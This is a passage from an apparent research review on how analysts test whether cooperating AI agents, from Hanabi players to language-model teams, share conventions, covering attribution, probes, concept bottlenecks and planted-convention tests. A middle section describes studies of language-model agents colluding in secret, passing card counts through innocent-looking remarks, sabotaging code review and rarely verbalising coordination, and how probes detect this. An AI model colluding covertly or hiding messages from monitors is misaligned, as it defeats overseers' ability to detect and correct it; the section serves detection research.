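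Substitution probably isn't the whole explanation, because disruption may also compound. The most frequent random control blocked 3.76 plays per game, fewer than the joint block. Extending the trend from the random controls suggests that disruption accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.84 points lost, leaving 0.81 for the conventions. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses avoids this extrapolation, but it doesn't rule out that random blocks would also lower the score more together than separately. A random block at the same frequency as the joint one would help settle this. The 2.03-point loss from blocking immediate colour-hint plays, which normally occur about ten times a game, has no published random control.

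### Why a large gap does not measure importance

The largest contributing category of plays accounts for a third of the agents' convention gap (7.1 of 21.3 percentage points), but blocking it lowers the score by only about 0.12 points more than random blocks do. The gap does not measure what the agents would have done without those plays.

Suppose a sender can get a white 1 played either with a red hint now or with a different conventional hint next turn. Plays after either hint could have large gaps, yet losing one of the two rules would delay the team by only a turn. A rule that warns a partner not to discard the only copy of a 5 might be much harder to replace, but it would add nothing directly to the gap, which counts only played cards.

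Fukushima and Puphal extend this warning to any interpretability method that ranks components by an observational measure and treats the ranking as importance. Occluding one signal at a time has a similar weakness. If a hint is duplicated, hiding one copy may have little effect because the agent can still use the other. To measure how much a group of conventions matters, the analyst has to block plausible substitutes together and compare the result with random blocking at the same frequency.

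Even this gives the performance drop only for a fixed pair of agents. Agents retrained under the block might find alternatives, so Fukushima and Puphal describe the drops they measure as upper bounds on the drop after retraining. A large drop also doesn't prove that a rule is a convention, since blocking a skill with no substitute would hurt any team.

### Policies built from named concepts

All the interventions on hidden states depend on finding the right direction first. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) avoids this search by using a concept bottleneck policy, which estimates a set of named concepts that people can understand, then chooses an action based on those estimates. An analyst can overwrite one estimate and observe the effect on the agent's actions and the team's reward.

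Changing what one agent represents about a teammate should affect the team's results if the agents rely on one another, but make little difference if they act independently. Grupen and colleagues report that this test reliably distinguishes the two cases, even in environments that agents could solve without coordinating. They also report evidence that the method can detect "lazy" agents, a common coordination failure. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* extends the method to social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. It builds a graph of how changes to one agent's concepts affect the others, and uses it to tell free riders from agents that provide a public service.

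Conventions in Hanabi could become much easier to test. If the receiver had a concept for "my second card is playable", the analyst could set it to true without a red hint, or to false after one, and check whether the receiver played the card. The analyst would not have to choose between a probe's weights and a pattern, or guess how large the intervention should be. Grupen and colleagues also report that their policies performed as well as ordinary ones.

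But detecting coordination doesn't show that the agents follow a convention, because two agents may need to know each other's positions just to avoid colliding. The analyst would still need agents from other runs to show that a different rule could have worked.

The bigger limitation is that someone has to write the list of concepts before training. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), a domain expert supplies the list and can correct mistaken estimates while the agents run. An expert can easily list the facts that matter in a game, but a convention may depend on something nobody thought to include. If the list for Hanabi covered only cards that hints had pointed at, it could not represent the finesse.

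Agents with such a list might never learn the finesse, or they might encode it in a concept meant for something else. If estimates can take any value between 0 and 1, for example, the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 could carry a private meaning. Changing that concept would then affect the agent's action for reasons that the concept's name doesn't suggest. If the agents had a memory that bypasses the concepts, they could encode the finesse there too.

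Supplying the concepts also weakens the evidence. An agent trained to estimate whether its cards are playable will represent playability whether or not it has a convention, so finding that information in its network is no longer evidence that it came from a hint. The added training may also lead the agents to adopt a different convention, as Hong's redesigned agents seem to have done. Poupart and colleagues' objection that such designs are hard to scale applies here too.

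The more recent *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Chen, 2025) puts the bottleneck in credit assignment, using cooperation concepts to determine how much credit each agent gets for the team's result. Changing one of these concepts could help explain how the credit was divided, but it would not test how a receiver interprets a hint.

Concept bottlenecks may be most useful for checking the other methods. Researchers could train a team whose convention has to pass through a known concept, then see whether attribution, probes and steering recover it without the concept's label. Nobody appears to have published such a test on cooperative agents.

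## Agents built on language models

Most of the agents discussed so far learned one game from scratch, so any meaning a signal had beyond the rules came from their training together. Agents built on language models have already encountered human conventions, including some for Hanabi, during pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. They signal with long passages of text instead of choosing among 20 moves. A team often consists of copies of one model with different prompts, so two agents may read a message the same way without having settled on its meaning together.

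### Choosing an output and a baseline

A written reply has no single logit to explain, because the same decision can be worded in many ways. One solution is to interrupt the model with a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each answer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) applies this method to a 14-billion-parameter model playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move, and after each sentence the researchers asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. They also deleted sentences one at a time and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for later text changed, which is a form of occlusion applied to whole sentences.

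Over 250 games against five fixed strategies, the model's answer about the opponent usually settled before its answer about the move. The answer about the opponent settled at a median of 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and at 88 per cent against tit for tat, which copies the model's last move. The answer about the move settled at around 98 per cent. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the round before abandoning that answer.

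The belief does not necessarily cause the move just because it comes first, and asking the question may produce an answer that the model would not otherwise have used. Against a random opponent, the model identified the strategy only 26 per cent of the time but gave the best move a probability of 0.87, because defecting is both the best reply to random play and what the model tends to do when unsure. The opponents were fixed programs, so no convention could form, but an analyst studying cooperating models could ask the same questions to get a definite output to attribute.

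In a cooperative team, the analyst would alter the partner's message instead of the model's own reasoning. Deleting a sentence can make the passage incoherent, so paraphrasing it is often better. If the paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but the receiver responds differently, the original wording itself probably carried a signal.

A fresh copy of the receiver that sees the task and the message, but none of the pair's history, can stand in for Hanabi's literal observer. The match is inexact because no set of rules defines what a paragraph guarantees. If the fresh copy responds the same way as the receiver, the meaning probably came from pre-training rather than from the pair. A probe can use the same baseline by testing what the receiver's hidden state adds to the fresh copy's.

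### The naming game

In the naming game, players meet in random pairs, each picks a name from a list, and both gain if the names match. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) runs this game with populations of 24 copies of the same language model, for each of four models. Each name was one of ten letters of the alphabet. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, and each agent saw a record of its last five rounds. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population.

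All four models converged on a single letter, three of them within 15 population rounds. The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won far more often than others, even with two models whose agents had no significant preference in their first choice.

To find out where this collective bias came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to the letters Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, 48.7 per cent in their second and 56.3 per cent in their third. The preference for M came from how the model handled mixed histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

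The researchers also added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn a consensus. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, the simulation's code prunes an agent's list to the matched name after a success, so the agent would trivially pick that name again. Second, the models may have read about such games in pre-training and may be reproducing the known result. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and said to repeat the successful move, but they were worse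 at predicting the global outcome. In the one answer printed in full, GPT-4.1 recognised a coordination game but didn't mention the naming game.

The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, replied to both points in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They say that the pruning rule is a standard part of the naming game and can even hinder a global consensus, since different pairs settle on different names. When they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were not recalling naming-game research, most of which involves populations. They add that a model reciting a known outcome would not abandon an established letter because of a committed minority. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the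 weaker letter without such a minority.

The pruning objection seems weak, because the agents in the Q and M test did not always repeat the letter after a success. They repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, and often switched after a later failure. The interviews are poor evidence for either side. A model that can name a game when asked may not use that knowledge while playing, and a model whose prompt describes two players will naturally answer "two players".

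The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Recognising a coordination game may lead a model to repeat what worked, but it doesn't determine which letter the model uses. The letter is a convention by Lewis's test, because another would have worked as well and others often won in other runs. People who know game theory can form conventions too, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students reach equilibrium more often in coordination games. Their objection is stronger against the claim that the models discovered how to coordinate.

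### A test that could separate the two accounts

Attributing an agent's choice to its record of past rounds would not show whether the convention emerged through play or the model recognised the game. The record should get a high attribution score in either case, because a model that recognised the game would also repeat what had worked.

Erasing the recognition would be more informative. The analyst could train a probe to tell passages about coordination research from similar passages about other research, then remove what it finds while the agents play. If the population stopped converging but its agents could still answer questions about the payoffs and their own history, recognition would explain much of the convergence. If it still converged, the leakage account would lose support. The test would need the same controls as amnesic probing. It would be difficult because a model can hardly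 represent that matching is rewarded without representing something close to "coordination game".

The choice of letter is easier to study. Every run of a given model starts from the same weights and, apart from the order of the letters, the same prompt, so a probe on an agent's first hidden state has almost no information for predicting which letter will win a particular run. It might still find a tendency towards M that the agent's first choice doesn't reveal. If shifting the hidden state against that tendency made M win less often, pre-training would explain the collective bias but not the outcome of any single run. Neither side reports such a test, though Barrie and Törnberg suggest sparse autoencoders as one promising way to look for leakage.

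### Conventions that models call natural

Cross-play results are harder to interpret when the agents are language models. Running the same model again changes only the random sampling of its words, so pairing it with a different model is closer to pairing agents from separate training runs. But models from different companies are trained on much the same text, so two of them may agree because both learned the same human habit.

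Agents built on language models often disagree about which convention to use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine small cooperative tasks, including the game in which Alice can use a lamp to tell Bob whether a pet is a cat or a dog. The models were told that their partner would be an independently developed agent, so the best plan was to remove the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro instead consistently used a lit lamp to mean "cat". In one failed game, it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then settled on that one as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention".

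Sharing weights didn't reliably help. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal conveyed nothing. A model can therefore act as if it shares a code with its copy even when it has no consistent code.

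Some models wrote programs to play the game instead of choosing each move, and these programs often relied on alphabetical order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and, mistakenly, "on" before "off", so they used a lit lamp to mean "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they used a lit lamp to mean "dog". In German the order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* precedes *Katze*. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue", or translating the whole description into German, also changed how several models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. An analyst can easily use such relabelling as an intervention. If a code changes with the names, it depends on associations from pre-training and not only on the structure of the game.

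Human conventions can also cause failures directly. In a reduced version of Hanabi, receivers often assumed that the partner giving hints followed the "Good Touch Principle", by which every hinted card will eventually be played, but the partner did not. An analyst who examined only the receiver might report a convention that the pair didn't share.

Better models don't reliably avoid these mistakes. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan that GPT-5.2 often missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate on five of the nine tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast's on six, but it also stopped agents from forming conventions in tasks that called for them. The instructed agents are therefore a useful comparison group, much like the first level of off-belief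 learning, although a model may not follow the instruction. The study examined behaviour and written reasoning but not the models' internal activity.

### Combining probes across agents

Researchers have mostly used probes on several agents at once for a narrower purpose, detecting secret collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. Core has 50 committee discussions from 17 fields and supplies the training data. Transfer has six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting the news. In Stego, blackjack players pass on the card count through innocent-looking public remarks.

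A linear probe gives each agent a score for how much its activity resembles a colluder's. The first version of the work, with four agents of whom two colluded, compared five ways of reaching a verdict on the whole group:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | The highest score of any agent |
| Deception split | The gap between the top two scores and the bottom two |
| Asymmetry probe | A classifier given the variance, range, split and mean of the scores |
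| Activation alignment | The average similarity between the agents' activity, without a probe |
| Sorted concatenation | A classifier given all the agents' activity, joined in order of score and compressed |

The results are AUROC values, each the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. All five methods scored 1.00 on Core. The asymmetry probe had the highest score on Transfer, 0.84. Activation alignment reached 1.00 on Stego but only 0.54 on subtler forms of collusion.

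The current version covers four models and adds statistics from hypothesis testing. In the simplest case, one of these is

Λ(X) = max_G p_G(X) / p₀(X)

where X is the agents' data, p_G is its probability density if group G colludes, and p₀ is its density if nobody does. Taking the maximum means that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance who is colluding. For every model, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Stego without any training on blackjack. Language models that read only the table talk failed to spot the collusion unless they had examples, and even with some, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 cases. No method was best throughout. Transfer was only partial in environments built by other researchers, where collusion arose without instructions. In one of these, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

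A card-counting code is a convention, but these scores show at most that some agents are coordinating. To work out what the agents' remarks mean, an analyst would train a probe to predict the card count from the receiver's activity, then compare the result with that from a fresh copy of the receiver that had heard the same remarks.

### Told to collude or choosing to

In NARCBench's own tiers, the colluding agents had instructions that the honest ones lacked, so a probe could score well just by detecting those instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instructions along with a note saying they had declined. On the benchmark's committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B, a probe trained by the published recipe could not separate colluders from decliners (0.46, where 0.5 is chance).

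They then trained two other probes. The honest examples for one included agents that had declined to join in. They trained the other, the decision probe, only on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join in.

| Comparison | Probe trained with decliners | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
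| Agents with the same prompt that joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The fall from 1.00 to 0.61 suggests that the first probe relied mostly on the prompt. Removing text also gives a probe inputs unlike its training data, which could explain some of the drop, but the decision probe kept more of its accuracy after the same cut. The decision probe is still a weak detector in practice. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 1 per cent of honest episodes, one version caught 45 per cent of attempts before the group voted.

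It also matters whether detection is tested before or after the vote. After the vote, checking whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.990, but the same rule could detect nothing beforehand. Testing after the vote therefore has the same fault as labelling a Hanabi agent's hidden states by its next action. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it, and their probes still identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. The probes may have detected the goal or some other trace of the extra training.

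An easy mistake when studying conventions is to teach a code to some agents through the prompt and then train a probe to separate them from the rest. The probe may learn only which agents received the code. A better comparison is with agents that received the code but ignored it, or that were free to choose whether to use it.

### Autoencoder features in Diplomacy

Even finding a candidate convention is difficult in long texts, because there is no short list of actions to tabulate. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to search for patterns in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. They trained a large Qwen model to play it and collected 6,400 game records from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play.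 They then passed the records through a different model, Gemma, whose autoencoder has about 262,000 features, and looked for features that became more or less common as training went on. Because these features come from Gemma, they describe what the agent wrote rather than what its own network encoded.

Single features were often uninformative, so Yan and colleagues used a language model to group similar ones into broader hypotheses. These included dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", adopting a Napoleonic persona and switching languages mid-conversation. They then tested whether each hypothesis helped language-model judges tell a passage from early in training from one produced late in training. Of the grouped hypotheses, 90 per cent helped significantly, compared with 45 per cent of those from single features and 21 per cent of those that a language model wrote from summaries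 of the games, although three experts had rated the summary-based hypotheses highly.

People benefited much less in two user studies, from which Yan and colleagues concluded that even features that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless" to humans. Some of the autoencoder's hypotheses did help with prediction, though. Adding findings to an untrained agent's prompt raised its score by 14.2 per cent, so at least some of them were useful for playing the game.

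These results don't show that the agents formed a convention, because the analysis tracked how one player's text changed over training, not how other players responded to it. Dividing the map into areas is a plausible candidate for a convention, since it solves a coordination problem and players could draw the borders differently. To test this, an analyst would have to replace a proposed border with another reasonable one and see whether the partner's armies stayed on their side of the new border.

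## How analysts come to report conventions that are not there

Analysts who report a convention that is not there have usually found a real pattern. The signal may carry information, or the agents may coordinate their actions, but something other than a convention is responsible. Such patterns are easy to mistake for conventions because each passes at least some of the usual tests.

### Signals that nobody acts on

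Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two things that communication requires. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if another agent's message changes its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained agents that kept signalling to partners that ignored them, so signalling does not imply listening, even though an agent would seem to have no reason to keep informing such a partner.

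Two agents played one-round games in which each had two, four or eight possible actions. Both could see a table of the payoffs each agent would receive for every combination of actions. Each agent in turn sent the other a symbol, and then both acted simultaneously. The researchers drew new random payoffs for every round, so the best action kept changing. The agents' interests only partly coincided, so these games were less cooperative than Hanabi.

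Speaker consistency measures signalling, as the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

With two equally common actions, the score ranges from 0, when the message reveals nothing about the action, to 0.69, when it reveals the action completely. The trained agents scored about 0.2, while random messages scored 0.001. A plot of one pair's policies also showed an agent clearly announcing its next action.

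The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the partner saw it. They also tried leaving the message output untrained, and using a separate network for messages.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner sees random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
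| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency was about as high when agents never received real messages as when they did. This happened because each agent normally used one network for both messages and actions, with a separate output layer for each. To act well, the network has to sort situations by the action they call for. The message layer takes its input from the same network, so its output reflects that sorting even if the layer's own weights are random.

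To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues substituted each possible message in turn and recorded how the partner's action probabilities changed. The resulting score was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89.3 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games. Some agents may have listened a little in the smallest games, but most of the signalling had no effect. Probes suggested that this was because the messages were redundant, since they could predict an agent's action from the payoffs about as well without its message as with it.

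Something similar could happen in Hanabi when a player hints only because it has nothing better to do. Its choice of hint will still depend on the cards it sees, so the hint will be informative whether or not the partner uses it. Probing the partner's hidden state won't reveal whether the partner uses the hint, but swapping the hint will.

The swap can also mislead. Silencing trained agents can lower their score even if their messages are empty, because the networks were never trained on silence. To measure how much communication helps, Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training new teams without a channel. Averaging over situations can also hide a receiver's reliance on messages. Suppose one agent always announces its action honestly and the other picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to a given announcement is one action in half of the rounds and the other action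 in the rest. The message and the reply are then uncorrelated across rounds, even though the receiver relies on every message. To detect this reliance, the analyst has to compare replies to different messages in the same situation.

### Human names for a private code

Agents can also communicate successfully in a code that doesn't mean what the analyst thinks it means. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a game in which a sender and a receiver see the same two pictures, of objects from different categories. The sender knows which picture is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different pictures from the same two categories, which should encourage symbols that stand for categories. An analyst who sees the agents succeed might conclude that one symbol means "beaver" and another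 means "bayonet".

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50.

| Agents trained with | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents communicated well about inputs that contained no objects. When the researchers switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between the two inputs rather than a fixed property of either one.

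The noise test alone cannot rule out that the agents use categories when there are some and other features when there are none. Their internal representations are further evidence against categories. In the game with shared pictures, the sender's and receiver's similarities between pictures had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the similarities in the input. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 inside the sender, while a cabin and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

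The input in these experiments came from a fixed vision network already trained to recognise categories. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies with this design show how a language relates to that input, not to the agents' own perception of it. The design could also make probe results misleading. Some information about categories may survive in an agent's hidden state just because it was in the input, so a probe for "beaver" could do better than chance even if the code does not use that category.

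These agents may well have a convention, but the analyst could report the wrong one. The same could happen with the level-5 Hanabi agents, since "a colour hint marks a card as playable" is a human summary of what they do. Hu and colleagues trace the conventions of the higher levels to the order in which level-1 agents hint at cards in a given situation. The next level learns to exploit that order, and later levels reinforce it. A colour hint might therefore mean something narrower, such as "this is the card that a level-1 agent would hint first". To tell the two meanings apart, the analyst needs moments when a card is playable but a level-1 agent would have hinted at a different one.

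Bard and colleagues say that describing a learned policy in terms of conventions is "merely a convenient abstraction", because the agents never explicitly encode any. That seems right, and it is a reason to test several descriptions of a rule instead of just the one human players would use.

### Two agents reacting to the same cue

Partners usually see much of the same situation, so their actions can be correlated even if neither responds to the other. In the games with random payoffs, for example, both agents could see the full payoff tables. One agent's message and the other's action both depended on the payoffs, so the two could be correlated even if the second agent ignored the message. Lowe and colleagues warn that a measure of influence must hold fixed everything else that can affect the receiver's action.

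In Hanabi, low stacks could prompt both a red hint and the play that follows it. The analyst can detect this by varying the stacks and the hint separately. If the receiver's action changes with the stacks but not with the hint, the hint isn't the cause.

A shared cue can also be the basis of a real convention. Two players could agree to hint when the deck holds an even number of cards and play when it holds an odd number. The opposite rule would work equally well. Agents with opposite rules would coordinate badly in cross-play, which would give the analyst good evidence of a convention, but the analyst might attribute the convention to an unrelated hint. Lowe and colleagues considered whether their agents were similarly using messages as a random public signal, much as drivers use a traffic light. They ruled this out because the messages revealed far more about the sender's action than random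 ones would.

### Good play that looks like a convention

An agent that plays a card without knowing its colour is often just playing well, though it may seem to be relying on a private agreement. Hu and colleagues found many cases in which this is the best move for an agent that reads hints literally, and their level-1 agent sometimes even plays a card it knows nothing about. A team also has lives to spare, so a gamble at good odds can be worth taking.

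The error comes from comparing the agent with a cautious player instead of a competent one. It is better to put a level-1 agent in the same position and see whether it makes the same move. Fukushima and Puphal give some support for using level 1 this way. When they paired five separately trained level-1 agents with one another, the convention gap averaged only 1.22 percentage points. They also caution that positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out, so the analyst should compare the agents situation by situation.

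For agents built on language models, a fresh copy of the receiver replaces the level-1 agent, because competent play by these agents includes whatever the model learned in pre-training. The naming-game dispute was partly about this point.

### How the tests come out

An invented example shows which tests separate these explanations. The candidate rule is that a red hint means "play your second card". The analyst has 1,000 moments just after a hint, and half of the hints are red. The second card is playable at 500 of these moments. Four different pairs of agents could have produced the records:

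- **Convention:** The sender hints red 90 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The receiver plays the card after every red hint and after no other.
- **Shared cue:** The stacks are low half of the time. Whenever they are, the sender hints red and the receiver plays its second card, but neither responds to the other. The card is playable 80 per cent of the time when the stacks are low and 20 per cent when they are high.
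- **Ignored signal:** The sender hints as in the convention, but the receiver plays the card 30 per cent of the time whatever the hint.
- **Good play:** The hint, together with earlier ones, literally settles whether the card is playable, and the receiver plays it if so. In this sample, the card is playable after every red hint and after no other.

In both the convention and the ignored-signal cases, the hint's literal information leaves the odds even, and the hint stays in the receiver's memory. For cross-play, the new partner comes from a run in which red hints had nothing to do with the second card.

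| Test | Convention | Shared cue | Ignored signal | Good play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the second card after a red hint / another hint | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 30% / 30% | 100% / 0% |
| Attribution: fall in that chance when another hint replaces red and the literal record changes to match | 100 points | 0 | 0 | 100 points |
| Probe for "second card is playable", given the hidden state | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
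| The same probe, given only the literal information | 50% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Signal swap: rise in the chance of playing when red replaces another hint and the literal information about the second card stays the same | 100 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-card plays that succeed with the usual partner / a new one | 90% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

Attribution and the probe on the hidden state both give strong results for good play, so an analyst who used only these would report a convention that doesn't exist. The analyst could catch the mistake with either the probe on literal information or a swap that keeps the literal information the same. Both probes give exactly the same figures for the ignored signal as for the convention, and only tests of the receiver's behaviour can distinguish the two.

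The swap identifies the convention in this table, but it doesn't establish what the hint means. A receiver that had learned a useless habit of playing its second card after red hints would give the same result. Cross-play would also miss the convention if every training run had produced the same rule. Real figures will be less clear-cut, since a pair of agents can follow a convention and react to a shared cue at the same time.

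### Testing the method on a planted convention

An analyst who studies ordinary agents can't check their findings, because nobody knows which conventions the agents have. A planted convention makes this check possible. The researcher trains agents to follow a known rule, and the analyst tries to recover it.

Some existing work comes close to supplying suitable agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an extra reward to train one member of a Hanabi team to follow a named human convention. They tried two conventions, with five seeds:

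- **5 Save:** If a teammate holds a 5 that no hint has touched, the agent loses a point for giving any hint other than "5" or the colour of such a card.
- **The Chop:** When it discards, the agent should discard its newest card that no hint has touched. It loses two points for discarding any other card, or one point for discarding when hints have touched its whole hand.

The agents learned to comply while still playing well, whereas agents without the extra reward complied much less with 5 Save.

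This set-up has some weaknesses as a test of attribution and probing. The reward depends only on the trained agent's own action, so it trains the agent to send a signal but doesn't ensure that the partner responds. Much of what 5 Save conveys is also literal, because a hint of "5" identifies a 5, which any competent player would protect. The extra meaning comes from the other hints. If a sender that follows the rule hints "3", the receiver can infer that none of the previously unhinted cards is a 5. A probe should therefore test for that inference in the receiver's hidden state after hints that don't mention 5s.

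The trained agent also receives its previous convention reward as an input, so a probe on it might only decode whether the agent had just broken the rule. Liu and colleagues trained a simpler version without the module that takes this input. Those agents also followed the convention, so they would be better subjects for a probe, although their teams did worse at the game.

*Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) adds human conventions, including the finesse, to the list of actions that agents can choose. When one agent starts a convention, the others get the option to continue it. Hand-written code determines which conventions are available before the network chooses an action, and turns any chosen convention into a move. The network therefore doesn't need to represent what a hint means. Swapping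 hints should reveal these conventions, but a probe could correctly detect no trace of them in the hidden state.

Nobody appears to have published a study that runs both attribution and probes on Hanabi agents with a planted convention. Liu and colleagues judged their agents by game scores and compliance, and Bredell and colleagues by how well their agents learned and played with various partners. A fuller test could go as follows:

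1. Train several pairs to follow the rule that a red hint means "play your second card", with rewards for both the sender's hint and the receiver's response.
2. Train other pairs to use the third card instead, which supplies the workable alternative that a convention requires.
3. Remove the extra reward near the end of training, and keep the pairs that still follow their rule because it helps them score.
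4. Add decoys, such as pairs in which the receiver never sees the colour of a hint, pairs that react to a shared cue, and pairs trained to read hints literally.
5. Give all the agents to an analyst who doesn't know which are which. Count the rules that the analyst recovers, the rules that the analyst gets wrong, and the conventions that the analyst reports in the decoys.

The decoys matter because a method that finds a convention in every team would recover all the planted ones. Even a method that does well on this test could miss conventions that emerge on their own, because a network rewarded for one specific rule might store it more cleanly than a rule that emerged without help.

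### What to report

Before looking at the test games, the analyst should write down the signal, its supposed meaning, the expected response and the results that would count against the proposed convention. The plan should also specify settings that could change the outcome, such as the attribution baseline, the threshold for selecting moments and the number of later turns to examine.

When Fukushima and Puphal repeated one of their blocking tests under a preregistered plan, the block's apparent benefit over frequency-matched random blocks fell from 0.25 points to 0.12. They think the original figure was too high because they had picked it from eight categories.

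A report should also list the hypotheses the analyst tested and rejected, including labels that a probe failed to predict. Without that list, readers can't judge how surprising the successes are. If an analyst tests 100 categories of play at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will pass by chance even if none has a real gap. Fukushima and Puphal tested many categories, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings at each level to 5 per cent.

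Readers need to know which games the analyst used to find the rule, which games the analyst used to test it, and which observations the error margins assume are independent. Fukushima and Puphal estimated a gap of 26.16 points for their human players. Treating each game as independent gave a 95 per cent interval of 25.31 to 26.99. But many pairs played repeatedly, and treating each pair as the unit gave a wider interval of 24.05 to 28.28.

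Playing more games doesn't make up for training too few seeds. The first level-5 agent had a gap of 21.68 points, with a margin of about 0.34 either way. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 1.53, so the narrow margin applies only to that agent, not to the training method. Reports should also include failed runs. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents for each version of their game. When both agents saw the same pictures, 96 pairs learned to communicate, but only 19 did when the pictures differed. Hong's reversal between three seeds and five is a good reason to publish each seed's result as well as the average.

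Finally, analysts should name the partners that their claim covers. Fukushima and Puphal, for example, limit their claim about human conventions to taught play. A narrow claim about the red hint might be that one agent plays its second card after a red hint from a copy of itself, that this held in games the analyst had not used to find the rule, and that agents from four other seeds responded differently.
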